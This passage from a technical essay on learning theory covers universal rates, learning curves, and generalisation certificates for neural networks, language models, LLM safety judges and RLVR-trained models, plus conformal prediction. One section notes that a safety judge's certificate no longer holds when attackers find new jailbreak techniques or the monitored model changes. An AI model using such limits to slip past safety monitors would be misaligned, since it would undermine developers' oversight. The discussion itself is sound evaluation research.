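In the example, the expected value of this sum is 1/4 + w/8 + w²/8, which increases from w = 0. B gets a positive weight only if the noise is strong enough to reverse this increase, which by Hoeffding's inequality has probability at most e^(−n/32). At n = 1,000, the star estimator's average excess risk is 0.000125, while Q-aggregation's excess risk is exactly zero except with probability at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

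Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that this holds for every finite set of predictors. With equal prior weights, Q-aggregation satisfies the minimax bound at every n and for every small δ, and its probability of having any excess risk falls exponentially on each distribution. None of the eight other methods they compared is known to do both.

With infinitely many predictors, a very small failure probability under one distribution can conflict with the minimax rate under another. Let predictor i answer 1 on input i and 1/2 on every other input, for every positive integer i, and add the predictor that always answers 1/2. Suppose all outcomes are coin flips, so that "always 1/2" is best, and that the probability of input i falls exponentially with i. Take n = 10,000 and an input with probability 1%. It appears about 100 times, and all 100 outcomes equal 1 with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁻³¹.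 This is far larger than e^(−0.01n), about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so a learner that guarantees a failure probability of e^(−0.01n) must still answer 1/2 after seeing 100 ones in a row. Under a different distribution, where the outcome on that input is always 1, such a sample is typical, and answering 1/2 gives an excess risk of 0.01 × ¼ = 0.0025, while the minimax rate at this n is of order 0.0001.

In the full construction, extra inputs help to identify the distribution, so one learner has the exponential guarantee. Another has the minimax rate, but no learner has both. For any function φ(n) between a constant and n, a learner can have, up to constants, a failure probability of e^(−n/φ(n)) on each fixed distribution and a uniform excess risk of 1/φ(n). With φ(n) = √n and n = 10,000, these are e⁻¹⁰⁰ and 0.01. Running Q-aggregation on the outputs of the two specialised learners, with prior weights that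 depend on φ, achieves this trade-off for every such φ.

### What an engineer can use

The universal guarantee does not provide a sample size. In the rare-input example, 299 examples are enough to keep the risk at or below 1% with probability 95%, whatever p is. If p = 0.1, 29 are enough, and if p = 0.005 the engineer needs none, because the risk is already below 1%. So the PAC figure can be ten or more times larger than necessary. But the engineer has to know p to benefit from a faster curve, and the data may not reveal it. If the rare input is absent from n examples, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n, which gives the uniform bound again.

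Like Hodges' estimator, a learner chosen for its universal rate can perform excellently in the limit on each distribution but still make large errors on some distribution at every sample size n. The trade-off for infinite classes means that this is sometimes unavoidable.

Universal lower bounds are stronger than uniform ones, because a single distribution has to stay hard at infinitely many n. Bousquet and colleagues cite a 1998 result by András Antos and Gábor Lugosi, who found, for every d, a class of VC dimension d on which every learner is subject to a lower bound of this kind. For any learner and any constant c below 1/2, some fixed distribution keeps the average risk above cd/n, which matches the PAC rate, at infinitely many n. The PAC envelope for these classes therefore does not depend on changing the distribution with n.

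### Measured learning curves

David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro tested the objection long before the universal theory existed. In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* and *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1992), they trained neural networks on simple functions and measured average performance as the sample size n grew. In some cases the error fell exponentially, much faster than the VC bound. In others it fell like 1/n, with a constant closely related to the one in the bound. Theories of the time attributed exponential curves to a gap between perfect performance and the next best, like the ε of a finite class, but Cohn and Tesauro found no evidence of such a gap.

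So both rates do occur, but many measured curves look like neither. Viering and Loog (2021) reviewed the evidence in *The Shape of Learning Curves* and found that well-behaved curves often follow an exponential or a power law, but that no single formula fits them all. A power law such as 1/√n does not contradict the three-rate theorem, because the theorem concerns the best rate that covers every distribution, and individual distributions can have curves of any shape.

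Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, uses the sum Σ p(x)(1 − p(x))ⁿ, now taken over all inputs, as a general model of learning from experience. If all inputs are equally likely, the curve is exponential. If the k-th input has probability proportional to 1/k², the sum is about 0.69/√n. The learner memorises the same way in both cases, and Novikov concludes that the shape of a curve mostly reflects how often different situations occur and reveals little about the learner. His model leaves out generalisation from one input to another, so this explanation is incomplete for a learner that does more than memorise.

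A measured learning curve is also weak evidence of the eventual rate. Suppose the model has only 1,000 inputs, with the same 1/k² probabilities. The class of all labellings is then finite, and its universal rate is exponential. Yet the curve stays fairly close to 0.69/√n up to about 100,000 examples, and the exponential fall is clear only after a few million. An analyst who stopped at 100,000 would fit a power law and could rightly use it to predict the effect of doubling the data.

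More data sometimes makes a learner worse, so even a fitted learning curve can mislead. Mohr and colleagues built the first Learning Curves Database from many learners on hundreds of classification data sets, and concluded that the large majority of curves fall steadily and flatten out. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a new version that records more points along each curve, found badly behaved curves more common than this suggested. Putting the input variables on a common scale improved some of them. Neither the PAC theorems nor the universal ones rule out such curves, since both only bound a curve from above.

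## Guarantees computed from the training data, and neural networks

Every PAC bound discussed so far has a term that grows with the size of the class or its VC dimension, and an analyst can calculate that term before collecting any data. For large neural networks, this term is too large for the bound to be useful. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, is one of up to 2^32,000,000 classifiers. The finite-class bound limits its generalisation gap to 10 percentage points only if the sample has about 1.1 billion examples. Networks of this size often predict well after training on tens of thousands of examples.

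### Networks that fit random labels

The count might be loose if networks trained in the usual way behave like members of a much smaller class. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard image-recognition networks without changing any settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. Their error on new images was 90%, the same as guessing, because the labels were unrelated to the images.

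A distribution-free bound on the generalisation gap must hold for real images with random labels, since these also come from a valid distribution, and the gap for them is 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the class and the sample size n has the same value for the true labels, so it must be at least 90 points there too, although the networks generalise well on those labels.

Regularisation, such as penalties on large weights, does not explain the difference. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) cites Zhang's finding that regularisation can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap. It adds that if the networks were effectively a simple class, they would have failed to fit the random labels, and the high risk would have appeared as high training error.

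The experiment comes close to measuring a standard quantity, the Rademacher complexity. For classifiers with outputs +1 and −1, it is the average over coin-flip signs uᵢ of the largest value of (1/n) Σ uᵢf(xᵢ) that any f in the class reaches. An analyst can estimate it from the sample by replacing the labels with coin flips, running ERM, and taking one minus twice the training error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

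R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + Rademacher complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

If the best classifier in the class gets 48% of the coin flips wrong, the complexity is 0.04. The bound for kernel methods came from the same calculation. A network that can fit any coin flips has complexity 1, which makes the bound vacuous. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, concludes that the measure is usually too weak for deep networks.

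### Counting only the classifiers that training returns

The analysis can leave out networks that training never produces. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, took this to its limit by considering only the classifiers that gradient descent returns in their examples, all with test error below some small ε. Even over this set, two-sided uniform convergence cannot give a bound smaller than 1 − ε on the gap between training and test error.

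A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Each input has one coordinate that carries the label, equal to +0.01 or −0.01, and a million coordinates of random noise whose squares add up to about 1. The weights are the sum of 1,000 training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. On a fresh input, the signal contributes 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1 to the score in the right direction, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 0.03, so the classifier misclassifies about 0.08% of inputs.

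Reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in the training sample gives a sample exactly as probable as the original. Each training input's own noise is part of the weights, so its reversed copy gets a contribution of −1, which outweighs the 0.1, and the classifier trained on the original sample gets all 1,000 copies wrong. Every sample is the reversed copy of another, so for every sample, the set of classifiers that training could return includes one with a risk of 0.08% and an empirical risk of 100% on that sample. The learner never returns that classifier from that sample, but uniform convergence still has to cover it.

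This failure does not contradict the theorem that binary classes are learnable exactly when they have uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability concerns a whole class, while the puzzle is why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution. The negative result concerns only two-sided bounds, because the classifier does worse on the sample than in general. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan's thesis, allows that uniform convergence might still work when training includes explicit regularisation.

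### Bounds that ignore the distribution

Many later bounds also used properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that no such bound can be close to the true risk for all algorithms and distributions when the class is large compared with the sample.

Suppose the inputs are uniform over d points that the class can shatter, and the sample has at most d/2 examples. Training returns a network f that fits the sample. Its risk is zero if the true labels agree with f everywhere, but about 25% or more if coin flips fixed the labels of the unseen points, as in the no-free-lunch proof. The sample and the network are the same in both cases, so any formula that estimates the risk from these alone gives the same estimate, which is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points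 in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that any such formula fails in this way for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

A formula that also takes the training algorithm into account can be more accurate for some algorithms. If an algorithm always returns the same network, for example, the training error is an excellent estimate of the risk. But no bound is accurate on every distribution for an algorithm that learns well enough. Gastpar and colleagues show this with parity functions, which check whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of ones. For any algorithm that learns a suitable subset of the parity functions, no formula estimates the risk to within 25 percentage points on every distribution.

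These theorems limit how tight a bound can be for all distributions. A bound can still be valid for every distribution and tight on the ones that occur in practice, and this approach worked. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples, and in 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues did the same for language models.

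### Paying for a description

The finite-class bound divides the failure probability δ equally among the predictors. An analyst can instead give each predictor f a weight π(f), fixed before seeing the data, as long as the weights add up to at most 1. If f receives the share δπ(f), Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all f at once,

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √( (ln(1/π(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

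The bound for each predictor includes a penalty that grows as that predictor's own weight shrinks, however large the class is. Structural risk minimisation for decision trees is an example, with larger trees given smaller weights.

We can conveniently choose the weights by giving each predictor f a binary description, with no description being the beginning of another. Let L(f) be the length of f's description in bits. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−L(f)) over all predictors is at most 1. We can therefore use 2^(−L(f)) as the weight π(f), and ln(1/π(f)) becomes L(f) ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit.

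Suppose an engineer freezes the weights of a large model that someone else trained and adapts it to a new task with an update that takes 80 bits to write down. The frozen model adds no bits to the description, because it was fixed before the engineer saw the sample. Recording the update's length takes another 11 bits in a standard code for whole numbers, unless the length was fixed in advance. With 91 bits, n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the square root in the bound is √((63.1 + 3.0)/20,000) = 0.057. The risk is therefore at most the training error plus about 6 percentage points, even though the engineer computed the training error on the same examples that determined the update.

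The bound would be 53 points for an update of 8,000 bits and vacuous for one of a million bits. Description length also explains the random-label experiment. A network trained on true labels can have a short description, but one that has memorised 50,000 random labels cannot, so its bound is vacuous, as it should be.

For a language model, the description can be a prompt. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for prompts that make a model detect hate speech, and weighted each prompt by the probability that a language model gives it after a short text naming the task. With 160 examples, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. A much longer prompt, found by searching only for accuracy, had a lower training error of 8.7% but a test error of 14.1% and a vacuous bound.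 The 46.8% bound is barely better than a coin flip, but it comes from very little data.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

A weight stored as an exact real number has no finite description. PAC-Bayes theory avoids this problem by certifying a distribution Q over predictors, such as a network that draws its weights afresh from a narrow range for each prediction. The prior P is a distribution over predictors fixed before the data. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state the standard theorem, which David McAllester proved and Andreas Maurer tightened in 2004. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

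average of R(f) under Q ≤ average of Rₙ(f) under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

The KL divergence measures how much Q differs from the prior. If Q puts all its probability on one predictor f, the divergence is ln(1/P(f)), and the theorem becomes the description-length bound with a slightly larger logarithmic term.

The proof uses kl(a‖b), the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities a and b. Maurer showed that for any fixed f, the average of exp(n kl(Rₙ(f)‖R(f))) over samples is at most 2√n. The same limit holds after averaging over f from P, because P does not depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the average under P is then at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. For any function g, the average of g under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(g) under P. Taking g to be n kl(Rₙ(f)‖R(f)) gives

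average of kl(Rₙ(f)‖R(f)) under Q ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

The square-root form follows because kl(a‖b) is at least 2(a − b)².

The kl form is tighter when the training error is low. For the 91-bit update, the right-hand side is 71.4/10,000. With a training error of 10%, the square-root form bounds the risk at 16.0% and the kl form bounds it at 14.0%. With no training errors, the bounds are 6.0% and 0.7%, respectively.

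If the prior gives each weight of a network a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q gives it mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the divergence is 1.93 per weight. With 100 weights and n = 10,000, the bound allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points. If the network also works with standard deviation 0.2, the divergence falls to 1.25 per weight, so a network that tolerates imprecise weights has a smaller penalty. The learning coefficient of singular learning theory also measures how much room there is around a good set of weights, but in the limit of large n.

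### Certificates for safety judges

Chatbot developers use language models as judges to classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certified such judges with the description-length method. They adapted five existing guard models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four data sets of labelled prompts and responses.

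The usual way to adapt a large model is LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones. Even compressed, the LoRA updates took 0.8 to 28 million bits on the largest data set. Lamb and colleagues used a much smaller update, with as few as one trainable number per layer. In a 32-layer model with one number per layer, the numbers take 64 bits when each is rounded to 2 bits. A shared 16-bit scale factor brings the total to 80 bits, instead of the 576 needed with a separate scale factor for each layer.

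| Data set | Examples | LoRA: test error | Tiny update: test error | Tiny update: certified error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9–11% | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8–12% | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11–12% | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14–15% | 16–21% | 17–23% |

The ranges cover the five models. Every LoRA certificate was vacuous, even with 300,567 examples. The certificates for the tiny updates were all non-vacuous, and with the most data they were within two points of the test error. But the judges with tiny updates were less accurate than the LoRA judges, by 2 to 7 points on BeaverTails and by more in some other cases.

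Lamb and colleagues tried several update sizes and roundings and kept the combination with the tightest certificate. Choosing this way would normally invalidate a bound, but here the bound stays valid as long as it counts the bits needed to record the choice, ten for a thousand options. Rounding to 2 bits gave tighter certificates on average on the two small data sets, while 4 bits was better on the two large ones, where the saved bits hardly mattered.

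### Coding a training run

A model trained from scratch has no frozen base, so its description must cover everything it has learned. Until recently the best bounds for large language models came from storing every weight in about 4 bits, which makes the description grow with the model even when the model has learned little. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe the training process instead. A student model learns from text that a teacher model selects:

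1. The student generates candidate batches of text from its own distribution, using pseudo-random numbers that anyone with the seed can reproduce.
2. The teacher, which trains on real data, accepts one candidate by a rule that gives the accepted text the teacher's distribution.
3. The code records only the number of the accepted candidate.
4. The student trains on that text, and the cycle repeats.

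Anyone with the initial student, the seed and the list of accepted numbers can repeat the training and recover the student exactly, without the teacher. Each number takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits to record, which is small when the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's. Recording real training text would take far more bits, because the code would have to cover every unpredictable word.

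For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes best use of computing power, the code takes close to one bit per parameter. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The certified gap in log loss is

C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

where C is about 0.69 times the number of description bits per training token, V is the number of possible tokens and Σ reflects the variance of the loss. With V = 50,257 and leaving out Σ, one bit per parameter gives a gap of 0.64 and four bits gives 2.03. Guessing uniformly has a loss of 10.8.

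The bound improved as the models grew, and it was tighter than one that assumed 4-bit storage with no loss of accuracy. The number of bits per parameter fell as a power of model size, so the gap would vanish if the trend continued. Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the best bound came after about one pass, and the bound correctly predicted gradual overfitting with further passes.

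The certificate covers the student but not the teacher that trained on the real data. Qiu and colleagues did not produce the code itself, because encoding can take time exponential in the KL divergence. They instead sampled directly from the teacher, which has the same effect on the student, and reported an upper bound on the code's expected length.

### Models trained on answers that a program can check

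In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The bounds above assume that the loss is a fixed function of the example and the predictor, but a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, solved this by treating the randomness as part of the input. Sampling a token is equivalent to adding independent random noise to each token's score and choosing the highest total, so the answer is a fixed function of the prompt and the noise.

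The bound depends only on the final model, not on how it was trained. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a teacher with an ordinary LoRA update, used it to train a student with a tiny update, and rounded each of the student's numbers to one of five values. The base model had 4 billion parameters. The four tasks were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, with between 440,000 and 2.5 million prompts each.

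The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy with an update about 15,000 times smaller. At 95% confidence, its certified accuracy was 6 to 11 points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's, so the improvement on these tasks was not just memorisation. On the three smaller data sets, the penalty for the update's length was 7 to 8 points, which corresponds to a length of several thousand bits. Evaluating every prompt would have taken too much compute, so Zhu and colleagues estimated the average reward from 4,096 of them, which lowered the certified accuracy by another 2 points.

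### Certifying the original network

All three certificates apply to a compressed or retrained model. To certify the network that an engineer actually wants to use, Bazinet and colleagues combine a certified substitute with unlabelled data. The original network can be wrong only where the substitute is wrong or where the two disagree, so

risk of the original ≤ risk of the substitute + probability that the two disagree

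Measuring disagreement requires no labels. Suppose the substitute has a certified risk of at most 14.0%, and the two networks disagree on 300 of 10,000 unlabelled inputs that neither trained on. The disagreement rate is then at most 3.3% with 95% confidence. Each of these two bounds can fail 5% of the time, so the original network's risk is at most 17.3% with at least 90% confidence. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and to two small language models.

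### What voids a certificate

The prior has to be independent of the sample. This is easy to arrange for the update but harder to verify for a frozen model that another company trained on undisclosed data. If the model had seen the 10,000 labelled examples, it could have memorised their labels, and an 80-bit update could then make no training errors and still do badly on new cases. Lamb and colleagues are not aware of their guard models having been trained on the four data sets, but nobody outside the companies that built the models can be sure.

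Dependent examples also invalidate the bound, as they do for a test set. If the 10,000 examples are ten near-identical messages from each of 1,000 conversations, the allowance for the 80-bit update rises from 6 points to 18. Successive tokens in a text are also strongly dependent. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) follows Lotfi and colleagues in cutting the text into long sequences, sampling these at random and counting each sequence as one example. Requential coding instead uses a theorem that allows each token to depend on the earlier ones. That theorem bounds the average loss when each next token is redrawn given the training text before it, which is not quite the loss on new documents.

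A certificate also covers only the distribution that produced the sample. For a safety judge, that distribution depends on the monitored model, its instructions and sampling settings, and the mix of users' prompts. The prompts can include attacks, as in the Egida data, which consist of attempts to get round a model's safety training. If attackers find a new technique after certification, or the developer updates the monitored model, the 95% guarantee no longer applies. The developer can recompute the certificate with labelled data from the new distribution. Zhu and colleagues likewise limit their guarantee to tasks drawn from the training distribution.

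### Conformal prediction

Users often want a range that will probably contain the next outcome, and a bound on the average loss does not give one. Conformal prediction turns any learner's predictions into such ranges, with a guarantee at every sample size. Like held-out testing, it uses labelled examples that played no part in training.

In the simplest version, the analyst fits the learner, computes its absolute error on each of n held-out examples, and sorts the errors. For 95% coverage, the range for a new example is the learner's prediction plus or minus the error in position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. With n = 999, this is the 950th smallest error. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and there are no ties, the new example's error is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 errors, so it is one of the 950 smallest with probability exactly 95%. With ties, the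 probability can only be higher. The argument does not depend on the learner or the shape of the distribution, so it holds for a linear regression, a random forest or a neural network. A learner that predicts poorly also gets 95% coverage, but its ranges are wide. With fewer than 19 held-out examples, the range is infinite.

The 95% coverage is an average over inputs, so it can be much lower for some of them. In the version of the dragging-force example where noise increases with weight, if the learner has found the right line, the conformal range is about ±2.18 at every weight. It contains the outcome for at least 98.8% of the objects at any weight in the lighter half, but for only 79% of the heaviest ones.

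No distribution-free method can remove this limit for continuous inputs without giving infinitely long ranges at almost every input. Outcomes could behave differently in a region around x so small that the sample almost certainly has no example there. A similar problem rules out confidence intervals for an unbounded mean. Analysts can partly overcome the limit by running the procedure separately for a few groups fixed in advance, such as light and heavy objects. Each group then has its own 95% guarantee but needs its own held-out examples.

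The 95% is also an average over held-out samples. The true coverage of the resulting ranges varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points for 99 held-out examples and 0.7 for 999. Like the certificates, the guarantee fails if the new cases come from a different distribution.

### Why not just use a test set?

A certificate computed from the training data is usually weaker than the interval from a held-out test. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) reviews PAC-Bayes bounds and concludes that the best ones for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split. If Zhu and colleagues had set aside 4,096 of their mathematics prompts, less than 1% of the total, Hoeffding's inequality would have certified the student to within 2 points instead of 6 to 11. It would have certified the teacher,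 which is more accurate, equally well.

The certificates are more useful when labelled data are scarce. Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with held-out bounds while varying the share of the data they held out. On the two smallest data sets, the certificate was tighter, by as much as 27 points, until they held out about 10% of the data. On Aegis, the two were equally tight when they held out about 1%.

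But the comparison favours the certificate, because a held-out test doesn't require a tiny update. Suppose an engineer sets aside 158 of the 792 Egida examples, trains an ordinary LoRA judge on the rest, and finds that it errs on 16 of the 158. The held-out bound that Lamb and colleagues use then gives an error of at most about 17% with 95% confidence, compared with 36% to 40% for the certificates on the tiny updates. The engineer gets a more accurate judge and a stronger guarantee, unless training on fewer examples makes the judge much worse. Like any test-set interval, though, the bound covers one judge and not the best of many.

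Researchers defend the certificates mainly as explanations. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal bound a frozen language model's loss by counting the internal features it uses. They concede that a Hoeffding bound on held-out data would be tighter, but object that it gives "no structural insight". Gastpar and colleagues likewise argue that a validation set measures performance after the fact, whereas a good theory would predict how a learner behaves under many conditions.

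It is less clear how much the certificates explain. Lamb and colleagues report that shorter updates had tighter certificates in 39 of 40 comparisons and present this as evidence about generalisation, but much of that agreement is built in because the certificate formula includes the length of the update. LoRA had the longest updates, yet generally the lowest test errors. When they chose among tiny updates by certificate, the average test error was 21.7%, against 20.9% when they chose by held-out error. The certificates guarantee a small gap between training and test error when the description is short, but a long description doesn't imply a large gap.

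Better evidence comes from quantities that predict behaviour they weren't designed to predict. Requential coding, for example, predicted that repeated passes over the data would cause overfitting. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose another quantity, which needs no test set. They train a network on growing portions of the training data and add up its log loss on each new portion before training on it. They then subtract the final network's log loss on the same data. The difference measures how much the network had to learn from the labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.9 or higher. They also prove that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper bound on a description length, which gives a generalisation bound.
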